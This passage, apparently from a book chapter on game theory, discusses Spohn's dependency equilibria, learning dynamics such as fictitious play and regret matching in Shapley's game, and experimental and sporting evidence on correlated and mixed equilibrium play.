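The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on the evidential comparison, hoping to show that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. As Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines it, a dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution in which every action *a* that a player uses satisfies

Σ p(s | a) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s | b) × u(b, s)

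for every alternative *b*. Here p(s | a) is the probability that the others do *s* given that the player does *a*. The obedience condition would have p(s | a) on both sides.

In Aumann's version of the game, one dependency equilibrium assigns probability 3/7 to mutual cooperation, 3/7 to mutual defection, and 1/14 to each outcome where only one player defects. Whatever a player does, the other does the same with probability 6/7, so both actions have an expected payoff of 12/7, or about 1.71. The coin toss between the two outcomes where only one player defects is not a dependency equilibrium, because a player's expected payoff is 0 given cooperation and 6 given defection.

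Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium, but if Rose never defects, the probability of Colin's action given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore considers distributions that approach certain mutual cooperation. Suppose mutual defection has a small probability ε, and each outcome in which only one player defects has probability ε². Given that Rose defects, Colin defects with probability ε/(ε + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Her expected payoff from defecting therefore approaches 1, while her expected payoff from cooperating approaches 2.

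Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a longer manuscript also called *Dependency Equilibria*, prove that any combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if every player does at least as well there as in some other dependency equilibrium. In Chicken, both drivers swerving for certain is therefore a dependency equilibrium. It gives each driver 6, whereas the best symmetric device gives each 5.25.

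Dependency equilibrium also permits some strange outcomes. Matching Pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, but in one of its dependency equilibria the pennies always match and the column player always loses. The column player accepts this because choosing either side would be a sign that the row player had chosen the same side. Spohn and colleagues describe a coordination game in which the players always miss each other and get nothing, because each expects that they would also miss if they, themselves, chose differently.

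Spohn recognises that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", as if each choice caused the other. He answers that the choices may have a common cause. Two criminals who have worked together for years may have shaped each other's thinking long before the police separated them. This makes the correlation believable, but it doesn't show that Rose should cooperate because of it. Their shared past has already affected Colin, and nothing she does now can change that. The correlation gives her a reason to cooperate only if she accepts the evidential comparison.

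### Evidential players in Aumann's model

A public coin toss in the concert game is a correlated equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium. The row player's expected payoff is 3 given that they go to Bach and 2 given that they go to Stravinsky, so a dependency equilibrium can't give both actions positive probability. Yet a player who has seen the coin land for Stravinsky would get nothing by going to Bach. The definition of dependency equilibrium depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on what the players have observed.

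We can include those observations by modifying Aumann's model. An evidential player compares the expected payoff from each action given both her information and the action itself. If Rose knows from the coin where Colin is going, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and she chooses as a causal reasoner would. Likewise, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an evidential player who already knows what the other has done will defect. The two kinds of reasoning can lead to different choices only if the player is uncertain about the other's action and her own choice would be evidence about it.

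This version has to drop Aumann's assumption that players' information includes their own action. Otherwise Rose would have to calculate what to expect if she defects, given that she cooperates. Dropping the assumption also changes what causal players can rationally do. Suppose two pennies always match, and neither player knows in advance how either will land. The column player thinks the row player is equally likely to show heads or tails, so both actions seem equally good, and the column player loses every time without violating causal rationality. As with the single shared coin, this is not a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's theorem rules it out only because the theorem assumes that players know their own actions.

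Another approach is to evaluate whole rules for responding to information instead of single actions. In Chicken, if opponents can detect that a driver's rule is always to go straight, they will swerve, and the driver will benefit from the rule. A causal reasoner can also see the advantage of adopting the rule before the opponent reacts to it. The two approaches differ when the driver has to decide whether to keep following the rule after the opponent has already detected it or failed to.

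### Which players the argument covers

The usual justifications for equilibrium do not favour the causal test. Spohn and colleagues point out that if players maximise expected payoff conditional on their own actions, public advice that is not a dependency equilibrium is self-defeating, just as advice that is not a Nash equilibrium is for causal players. They also prove a counterpart of the results about players knowing one another's conjectures, namely that if players know one another's beliefs and know that everyone is rational in the evidential sense, those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium.

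Nash equilibria pass both tests because the players act independently, so p(s | a) and p(s | b) are equal. Evidential players can therefore play any Nash equilibrium, but Aumann's theorem does not apply to them when they see their choices as evidence about each other. Twins who share a prior and know each other to be rational in the evidential sense may both cooperate, which no correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma allows. The fact that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium therefore supports Nash play only for players who judge deviations causally, or whose choices tell them nothing new about the others.

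## Shapley's game: where learning leads

For the descriptive reading, it is enough that people who play a game many times drift towards a Nash equilibrium. Nash suggested this himself, in the thesis that also contains his argument about rational predictions, and called it the "mass action" interpretation. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, quotes the passage at length.

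### Nash's populations

Nash imagined a large population of people for each position in a game. In every round, randomly chosen people, one from each population, play the game together. They don't need to understand the whole game or do any complex reasoning, but they gradually learn the average payoff of each action. Nash then supposed that the share of each population choosing each action had become stable. The people who meet have not collaborated, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the shares. If people use only the actions with the highest average payoff, every action in use is a best reply to the other populations' shares, and the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

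Nobody has to randomise. In Matching Pennies, half the row population could always show heads and the other half always tails. Random matching also gives a reason for the independence that was hard to defend in the three-player game, since strangers have no shared history to link their choices. The populations do have to be large. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that some equilibria have no such counterpart in finite populations.

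However, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the shares are stable. At the seminar, Jörgen Weibull compared two ways people might adapt. If they tend to switch to actions that do better than average, including actions that nobody is using yet, then any state in which the shares stay constant is a Nash equilibrium. If they only imitate actions already in use, the shares can also stay constant outside a Nash equilibrium, because a whole population may keep choosing a losing action if nobody tries another. Even with imitation, though, a state that is stable against small disturbances must be a Nash equilibrium. Reinhard Selten presented a similar result about genes, which he had proved with Peter Hammerstein. In a standard genetic model, natural selection and mutation must lead to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, if they converge at all.

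Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, argues more broadly that people in evolutionary models reach Nash equilibrium in a range of settings, and that these models justify the concept better than the traditional arguments do. But Weibull's and Selten's results concern processes that settle down, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which a natural way of learning never settles down.

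### A game that keeps learners moving

Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, used these payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Rose wins on the diagonal, Colin wins in three of the other cells, and nobody wins in the remaining three. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability ⅓ and wins one time in three.

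They can do better with a mediator who never recommends a cell in which nobody wins. Suppose the mediator picks each of the six winning cells with probability 1/6. If Rose hears "top", Colin has heard "left" or "right", each with probability ½. Top and bottom then each win half the time and middle never wins, so she is willing to obey. The same reasoning applies to Colin, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each player wins half the time. No correlated equilibrium is worse for either player than the Nash equilibrium, in which each wins a third of the time, because a player who ignores the mediator and picks an action uniformly at random wins a third of the time whatever the other does.

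George Brown had proposed a model of learning called fictitious play around 1950. In each round, both players choose a best reply to the frequencies with which the other has chosen each action so far. Suppose Rose and Colin begin with top and left, and keep their current action if there is a tie. Their play then goes through these runs:

| Play | Winner | Rounds in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | Rose | 1 |
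| Top, right | Colin | 2 |
| Bottom, right | Rose | 4 |
| Bottom, centre | Colin | 7 |
| Middle, centre | Rose | 12 |
| Middle, left | Colin | 19 |
| Top, left | Rose | 29 |
| Top, right | Colin | 44 |

Whoever is losing eventually switches, and the switch makes the other player the loser. The runs get longer because Rose doesn't respond to a new action of Colin's until he has played it more often than his previous favourite, which had a long run of its own. Shapley showed that the lengths grow exponentially. Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each circuit of the six cells takes nearly ten times as long as the last.

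The frequencies therefore never settle. When Rose returns to top in round 46, she has played it in 7% of the rounds so far. When she leaves it after round 118, that share has risen to 64%. The later swings are slightly smaller, but they don't shrink to zero, and each action's share eventually moves between about 13% and 59%. Shapley proved that the same thing happens in a class of games whose payoffs have a similar order, so the failure to settle doesn't depend on the exact numbers or on how players break ties. His intuition was that fictitious play fails only in games with elements of both coordination and competition.

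The cycle also shows how unintelligent these learners are. In the last run in the table, Colin plays right 44 times in a row, and Rose plays top and loses every time because she treats his whole history as draws from one fixed mixture. Anyone watching would see that he had changed.

Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that fictitious play can fail to converge even in some coordination games, but that players learn to coordinate in those games if they eventually forget old actions and sometimes act at random. Forgetting has a different effect in games like Shapley's. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) found that when players give more weight to recent experience, the average of play over time often converges, although the players' beliefs keep cycling.

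An average of this kind can look like a Nash equilibrium without being one. If play cycled regularly through the six winning cells, spending equal time on each, each player would choose each action a third of the time, as the Nash equilibrium requires. But the joint frequencies would be 1/6 on each winning cell, which is the mediator's correlated equilibrium. An observer who looked at each player's choices separately could not distinguish the two. This matters for experiments such as those in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, which found average play close to equilibrium alongside strong cycles.

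### Regret matching

Fictitious play doesn't bring the joint frequencies to a correlated equilibrium in Shapley's game either. By round 118, Rose has played top 76 times, 30 of them against left and 46 against right. If she had played bottom in those 76 rounds, she would have won 46 of them instead of 30.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2000, built a rule of learning on this comparison. Suppose a player chose action *a* in the last round. For each alternative *b*, the player calculates

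D(a, b) = (1/t) × Σ [u(b, s) − u(a, s)],

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, and the sum runs over the rounds in which the player chose *a* and the others chose *s*. This is how much more the player would have earned per round by choosing *b* on every one of those occasions, with the others' actions unchanged. If the number is positive, it is the player's regret. The player then switches to *b* with a probability equal to the regret divided by a fixed constant, and otherwise repeats *a*. The constant has to be large enough to leave some chance of repeating.

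Here is one way that play could begin in Shapley's game if the constant is 5:

| Round | Play | Rose's regret | Colin's regret | Chance of a switch next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, left | None | 1, for not playing right | Colin, 1/5 |
| 2 | Top, right | None | None | None |
| 3 | Top, right | 1/3, for not playing bottom | None | Rose, 1/15 |
| 4 | Top, right | 1/2, for not playing bottom | None | Rose, 1/10 |
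| 5 | Bottom, right | None | None | None |

Colin happens to switch after round 1. After round 2, Rose has won once with top and would have won once with bottom, so she has no regret. She loses again in round 3, which puts bottom one win ahead and makes her regret ⅓. She stays with top for round 4, loses, and then switches to bottom. Colin loses round 5, but he has won three times with right and would have won only once with centre, so he has no regret yet. Neither player can switch until after round 8. By then centre would have beaten bottom four times, so Colin's regret is (4 − 3)/8 = 1/8, and he switches with probability 1/40.

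The rule moves players towards actions that would have been better, not just the best one, and makes them less likely to switch when their regrets are small. It must also leave them some chance of staying put. Otherwise, two people who want to match but start out mismatched could keep switching at the same time and never match.

If we group the past rounds by what the others did, the regret formula becomes

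D(a, b) = Σ z(a, s) × [u(b, s) − u(a, s)],

where z(a, s) is the fraction of all rounds in which the player chose *a* and the others chose *s*. This is the sum from the obedience condition with its sign reversed and with observed frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities. So if no player has any regret, the record of play is itself a correlated equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, then with probability 1 the joint frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players need to know only their own payoff functions and everyone's past actions. A modified version works even for players who see only their own actions and the payoffs they received.

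The theorem concerns frequencies over the whole history, and it doesn't imply that behaviour in any particular round looks like an equilibrium. The frequencies eventually stay within any given distance of the set of correlated equilibria, but they needn't converge to a point. Hart and Mas-Colell note that if the frequencies ever entered the set for good, all regrets would be zero and the players would repeat their last actions forever, which is possible only at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Shapley's game has no such equilibrium, so its frequencies must keep leaving the set, by ever smaller amounts. Each player's average payoff will still end up at or above the Nash payoff of ⅓, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

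Hart and Mas-Colell credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with the first result of this kind, published in 1997. In Foster and Vohra's model, players forecast each other's actions and choose a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, so in the rounds where Rose gives right a 70% chance, for example, Colin plays right about 70% of the time. Whenever Rose plays top, it is a best reply to her forecast, and her forecasts across those rounds match, on average, what Colin did. Top is therefore a best reply to his actual frequencies in those rounds, which is what the obedience condition requires.

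Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version of their rule that works even if only one player uses it. Rose treats her regrets as rates at which probability flows between her actions, and chooses probabilities so that the flow into each action equals the flow out of it. The mediator used the same balance in the proof that correlated equilibria exist. Rose's regrets then shrink to zero whatever Colin does, roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Simple regret matching lacks this guarantee, because an opponent who knew the rule could keep her regrets from shrinking to zero.

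However, having no regret doesn't mean she couldn't have done better. The regret calculation holds Colin's past actions fixed, but in a repeated game he might have acted differently if she had. Suppose they repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and he always copies her previous move. If she defects every time, she gets 1 per round and has no regret, since cooperating against his defections would have given her 0. But if she had cooperated throughout, he would have too, and she would have got 2 per round.

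### Why the same approach doesn't reach Nash equilibrium

In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell gave two reasons to doubt that a better rule could lead players to Nash equilibrium. All the players see the same history, which can correlate their actions just as a shared coin does. The set of Nash equilibria is also much more complicated than the polytope of correlated equilibria.

In 2003 they proved a more definite result about uncoupled rules, in which players don't use one another's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, describe it as showing that such rules can fail to converge even when a game has only one Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers deterministic rules for adjusting current play. Its restriction on information is realistic, since people rarely know exactly what others want, and regret matching also satisfies it. A player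 who knows only their own payoffs can therefore help play reach a correlated equilibrium, but can't rely on a deterministic rule of this kind to find a Nash equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction and asked whether any deterministic rule could work if the players knew everything about the game. They required the rule to keep players at any Nash equilibrium they start from. They also required a continuous measure of progress that decreases whenever play is out of equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They found a three-by-three game for which no rule meets these conditions.

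Their proof depends on the shape of the equilibria, which form a closed loop in this game. If every pair of mixed strategies flowed steadily down to the loop, the set of all pairs would have the same topological features as a thin band around the loop, including a hole in the middle. But the set has no holes. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extends the result to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its method rules out convergence even if players tolerate missed gains of up to about 0.09.

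The theorem is narrower than the claim that players cannot learn Nash equilibrium. The game with the loop is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain coincidences that almost any small change would destroy, although the theorem's approximate version also covers games near it. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge, in which players move straight towards one chosen Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, they could move towards choosing every action a third of the time. But somebody has to find the equilibrium first, so this is hardly a model of learning.

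The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. If players keep jumping to randomly chosen strategies, they will eventually land very close to a Nash equilibrium, though the wait can grow exponentially with the size of the game. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell found a less crude random rule that reaches approximate equilibria without using other players' payoffs. Finding an equilibrium is easier still in large games that have one in definite actions. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that if there are enough players, a simple rule finds such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. Shapley's game and Matching Pennies have no such equilibrium.

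### How hard the equilibria are to compute

A correlated equilibrium is easy to compute from a table of payoffs. Shapley's game has nine unknown probabilities and twelve obedience conditions, all of them linear. Finding a solution, or the one with the highest total payoff, is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the table. The table itself grows very quickly with the number of players, but that is a difficulty of writing down the game.

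Nobody knows a method with this property for Nash equilibrium, even for two players. Computer scientists proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The result concerns the worst cases, and small games can be easy, as Shapley's is. Still, it weakens the common defence that players will eventually reach equilibrium, because whatever they do to get there amounts to a computation.

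This doesn't quite settle whether learning can reach Nash equilibrium, because a rule might have easy steps but need an enormous number of them. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that no rule with easy steps converges to Nash equilibrium in every game unless P = PPAD, which would make Nash equilibria easy to compute. They prove hardness results for two families of convergent rules. They also prove that a rule with easy steps can't have an easily computed measure of progress unless PPAD equals a smaller class, and researchers believe the two are different.

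Biggar and colleagues left the general conjecture open in their February 2026 paper, and they show why it may stay open for some time. The usual proof would evaluate the rule at various points and work out an equilibrium from the results, but for a convergent rule those results can be useless. They conclude that Nash equilibrium has become less attractive as a solution concept. They would rather define a game's outcome as wherever the replicator dynamic, a standard model of adjustment, eventually leads.

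These results make learning a better argument for correlated equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium. In every finite game, simple rules bring the frequencies of play to the set of correlated equilibria, but no comparably simple rule is known to do the same for Nash equilibria. Although every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, a process that approaches the set of correlated equilibria need not approach a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, regret matching could satisfy the theorem while each player wins half the time and play never comes near the Nash equilibrium.

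### Where learning does reach Nash equilibrium

Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception. Suppose that after many rounds neither player would have done better with any fixed action, and that Rose has won *w* per round on average. None of her actions would have earned more than *w* per round against Colin's past frequencies, so if he uses those frequencies as a mixed strategy, she can expect at most *w*. By the same argument, her past frequencies guarantee her at least *w*. Each player's frequencies are therefore a maximin strategy, and in a zero-sum game two maximin strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the players' regrets are small rather than zero, their frequencies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

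Fictitious play also converges in these games, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951, but it can be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan studied games in which the row player wins 1 from the column player when both choose the same one of *n* actions. They showed that, with some ways of breaking ties, the error after *t* rounds shrinks only in proportion to 1/t^(1/n). Rose's payoffs in Shapley's game have this form with *n* = 3, so if Colin's payoffs were simply the opposite of hers, the players might need eight times as many rounds to halve the error. Also, only the averages converge, and Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which these look excellent while actual play is periodic or even chaotic.

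Berger lists other games in which fictitious play leads beliefs to Nash equilibrium, including every game with two players and two actions each. But the players can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the two hunters from the stag hunt start with one hunting deer and the other hare, and keep their current action when there is a tie. Under fictitious play they swap roles again and again but never choose the same animal. In the long run each hunts deer half the time, as in the coin-toss equilibrium. But whoever hunts deer is always alone and gets nothing, so each hunter averages ½, when hunting hare every time would have given 1. Each hunter's frequencies match a Nash equilibrium, but the joint frequencies are not even a correlated equilibrium.

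Regret matching uses the record of joint play, so it can't get stuck in this way. If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that must be the Nash equilibrium, and the joint frequencies under regret matching converge to it. Examples include Matching Pennies, Bernheim's three-by-three game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game with a safe alternative. In the last of these, if both players use regret matching for long enough, each of the four cells will come up about a quarter of the time, although neither player gains anything by tossing a fair coin.

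## Experiments and professional sport: do people play equilibrium?

Researchers use experiments to check whether people play as models of learning predict they will in the long run. To test correlated equilibrium, an experimenter acts as the mediator, announces a distribution of recommendations and counts how often people follow them. To test a mixed Nash equilibrium, researchers watch people play without a mediator and check whether they choose each action with the equilibrium probability and stay unpredictable.

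### Following a mediator's advice

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 39, 39 | 9, 48 |
| **Straight** | 48, 9 | 3, 3 |

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave subjects recommendations from a random device. With probability 0.25, it told both players to swerve. Otherwise it told only one to swerve, with each player equally likely to be chosen. If everyone obeyed, each player would average 31.1, compared with 20.4 in the mixed equilibrium. The paper reports that subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than 31.1.

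Cason and Sharma then had subjects play against robots that always obeyed the device, and this time the subjects obeyed it too. They still did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for the other player's payoff doesn't explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects facing humans disobeyed because they did not know what the others expected. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires that kind of knowledge.

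The payoffs make this plausible. A player who is told to swerve and trusts the other to obey expects 21 from either action, because this is the best symmetric device for the game. A little distrust is therefore enough to make disobeying the better choice. If opponents follow each recommendation only 80% of the time, they go straight slightly less often, and going straight yields 22.8 against 22.2 for swerving.

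Duffy and Feltovich wanted to know whether people obey because a device is an equilibrium, because it pays well, or because they want to please the experimenter. They recruited 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, to play Chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in half of the rounds. Each driver got 7 if both swerved and 0 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got 3 and the other got 9. Each group saw one of four devices:

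| Device | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Crash | Payoff to each if all obey | Advice followed | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| "Nash" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| "Bad" | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good" | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often people would match the advice by chance if they ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium. Agreement exceeded this rate by 20 percentage points with the good device and 17 with the Nash device, but by only 6 with the bad device and 2 with the very good device.

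The very good device is the only one of the four that is not a correlated equilibrium, since a driver told to swerve would rather go straight. By the last five rounds, subjects followed its recommendations only 51% of the time, so they were not simply doing as they were told. Forges and Ray summarise the experiment as showing that people followed about 75% of recommendations from an equilibrium and 53% of the others. This summary is misleading because the 53% figure is for the bad device, which is also a correlated equilibrium.

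The results for the bad device are harder to explain. A driver it tells to swerve loses 3 by disobeying when the opponent obeys, six times the loss under the good device. Yet subjects obeyed this instruction 63% of the time under the bad device and 73% under the good one, so the strength of the incentive can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that subjects doubted whether others would follow a device that made everyone poorer, and such doubts tend to be self-confirming. At the rates of obedience that Duffy and Feltovich observed, a driver told by the bad device to go straight could expect 5.36 from obeying and 5.38 from swerving.

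Even the good device barely raised the players' earnings. They averaged 5.44 points per round with it and 5.39 without any advice, but would have averaged 6.33 if they had always followed its recommendations.

### Risk, fairness and commitment

A public device removes any doubt about what the other player has heard, which might make people more willing to obey. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 96 subjects, each of whom played 20 rounds of Chicken under one device. Each driver got 14 if both swerved and 2 if neither did. If only one swerved, that driver got 11 and the other 17. The public device tossed a coin between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves. The private device chose among those two outcomes and "both swerve" with probability ⅓ each. If both drivers obey, each averages 14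 under either device.

Subjects followed 78% of the public recommendations and 72% of the private ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger differences were between the two instructions:

| | Told to swerve | Told to go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Public device** | 88% | 69% |
| **Private device** | 75% | 65% |

Bone and colleagues chose the payoffs so that disobeying either private instruction would lower a player's payoff by 3 against an obedient opponent. But a driver privately told to go straight faced an opponent who had been told to swerve and complied only three times in four. Going straight then yielded 13.31 on average and swerving yielded 13.26, so the driver had almost no incentive to obey. For a driver told to swerve, obeying was still better by about 2.4. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players also swerved in the hope of reaching the cooperative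 outcome, in which both get 14, and the data fit either motive.

Fairness matters more clearly when one player has to accept a bad deal. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, ran an experiment with 288 subjects in Istanbul. Two players earned nothing unless they chose different actions, and one of the actions paid more than the other. In each round a computer recommended the better action to one player and the worse action to the other, with equal chances. Each group played one of six versions:

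| Payoffs to favoured and unfavoured player | Unfavoured players who obeyed | Favoured players who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% |

For someone who cares only about money and trusts the other player, obeying is best in every row. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the pattern to inequity aversion. Some people would rather both players get nothing than get 1 themselves while the other gets 13.

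Part of the pattern can be explained without such a motive. In the last row, 8.3% of the favoured players failed to take the better action, so an unfavoured player's expected payoff was about 0.92 from obeying and 0.083 × 13 = 1.08 from disobeying. In the row above, disobeying had a larger advantage. But a later part of the experiment, in which one player in each pair could choose whether to ask for recommendations, is harder to explain this way. In the version with payoffs of 10 and 1, 98% of the favoured players obeyed, so disobeying was worth only about 0.2 to the other player, yet half of the unfavoured players still disobeyed. Unless they badly misjudged their opponents, they were giving up money to avoid an unequal result.

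People are far more reluctant to commit to a device before they hear what it recommends. *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) used the three-by-three game from the discussion of coarse correlated equilibrium, with 5 in place of each 7. The device picked one of the three diagonal cells at random, which gives each player 3.33 on average, while the game's only Nash equilibrium gives each 3. In the main treatment, both players committed in only 31 of 480 pairings, or 6.5%. When both refused, they played the Nash equilibrium 78% of the time.

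The device is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, so committing together was also an equilibrium of the game the subjects faced. The subjects were not avoiding risk for its own sake either. When Georgalos and colleagues offered individuals a sure £3 or a lottery over £2, £3 and £5, the individuals chose the lottery 71% of the time.

Committing is risky because its payoff depends on what the other player does. It is better than refusing by ⅔ if the other player also commits, but worse by 4/3 if the other player refuses and plays the Nash action. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the other player is more than ⅔ likely to commit, and subjects committed in only about 22% of their individual decisions. Georgalos and colleagues likewise interpret the refusals as a choice of the safer equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff.

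In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), robots played the games and people designed recommendation devices for them. The robots obeyed only if obedience maximised their expected payoff. Designers earned nothing unless the robots followed every recommendation. If the robots did, designers earned more the better the device was for the worse-off robot. Each designer had five attempts at each of five games. In a game like the concert game, 79% found the best device, and in Matching Pennies 73% did. In two versions of Chicken, more than 90% found a device the robots would follow, but only 18% and 30% found the best one.

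In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only workable device always recommends defection, 37% of designers succeeded. Many gave too much weight to mutual cooperation, which the robots would never accept. A designer has no reason to distrust a robot's rationality or to give up earnings to help it, so these failures look like reasoning errors. Anufriev and colleagues think people find equilibrium hardest to work out when it conflicts with cooperation.

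### Correlation without a mediator

Players who can talk to each other may not need a correlation device. *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998) examined a three-player version of Matching Pennies. If all three pennies match, the first two players win 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise, the first two lose 1 each and the third wins 2. Before choosing, each player could message one or both of the others.

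If all three toss fair coins, the pennies match a quarter of the time, and the first two players average −½. No Nash equilibrium is better for them. But if those two privately agree on a side that the third player can't guess, all three pennies match half the time and the first two players average 0. This is a correlated equilibrium in which the secret agreement replaces the mediator. Duffy and Feltovich report that the first two players' choices were highly correlated, and Moreno and Wooders conclude that Nash equilibrium's presumption of independent behaviour is inappropriate in this setting. The result supports Aumann's doubts about independence, although here the correlation came from conversation rather than from a shared background, as in his business school example.

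It is less clear what happens when players can't talk. In the rounds without advice, Duffy and Feltovich found little sign of correlation. Both drivers swerved 34% of the time, only one swerved 50%, and they crashed 16%. The mixed equilibrium predicts 36%, 48% and 16%. Subjects would also have earned about the same with the action they didn't choose, as the theory requires.

Only seven of the 16 sessions behind these averages settled close to the mixed equilibrium. In the others, play leaned towards one of the equilibria in which one side swerves. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, offer a reason why groups might differ. They let people adjust their actions continuously in a Hawk–Dove game for two minutes at a time. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same people played as two separate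 populations, with labels that had no effect on the payoffs, they moved towards a very unequal equilibrium in which one population plays hawk and the other dove.

According to Anufriev and colleagues, an experiment published by Friedman and others in 2022 suggests that people may also learn to correlate their actions without a device, as we would expect from learning rules such as regret matching. Forges and Ray describe this line of work as recent, and it has so far produced much less evidence than the experiments with recommendations.

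### Cards, serves and penalty kicks

In a repeated zero-sum game, mixed equilibrium play implies two predictions, and either can fail while the other holds. Every action a player uses should succeed equally often, since otherwise the player would switch to the better one. A player's choices should also show no pattern over time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

Barry O'Neill tested whether people play equilibrium with a card game in *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games* (1987). Each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both put down one card. The row player wins if both play the joker or if they play different number cards. Otherwise the column player wins. In equilibrium, each plays the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, and the row player wins 40% of the rounds. Because a player can only win or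 lose, attitudes to risk don't affect the choice of card in a single round.

Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each. Row players used the joker about 36% of the time and column players about 43%, and row players won close to 40% of the rounds. O'Neill took this as good support for the theory.

James Brown and Robert Rosenthal disagreed in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (1990). They found that the frequencies differed from the predicted ones by more than chance would explain, and that many players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. The overall frequencies also contradict the prediction that each card should win equally often. Against row players who used the joker 36% of the time, a column player's joker would win about 64% of the rounds and a number card about 57%. The overall win rate did not reveal these failures.

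Professional athletes have more practice and more to gain. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten matches between leading male tennis players. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the theory predicts that the server should win the same share of points either way. Walker and Wooders compared the two win rates in 40 situations, one for each server and side of the court in each match. They could reject equality at the 5% significance level in only one, while chance alone would produce about two rejections. The theory also predicts that players choose the direction of each serve independently of earlier serves, but they switched direction too often for this to be true.

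Ten matches are too few to reveal small differences. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023). Even in this larger sample, men's win rates were very close to equal. Women's win rates fitted the theory less well, and better-ranked players came closer to it. Both men and women still tended to switch direction too often.

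In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong found less support for equilibrium play when they included serves aimed at the receiver's body and calculated the chance of winning a whole service game. They rejected the prediction that every serving strategy does equally well, and found that most of the elite servers in their data could win more often with a different strategy. Players can therefore do equally well on single points with different serves and still make mistakes elsewhere.

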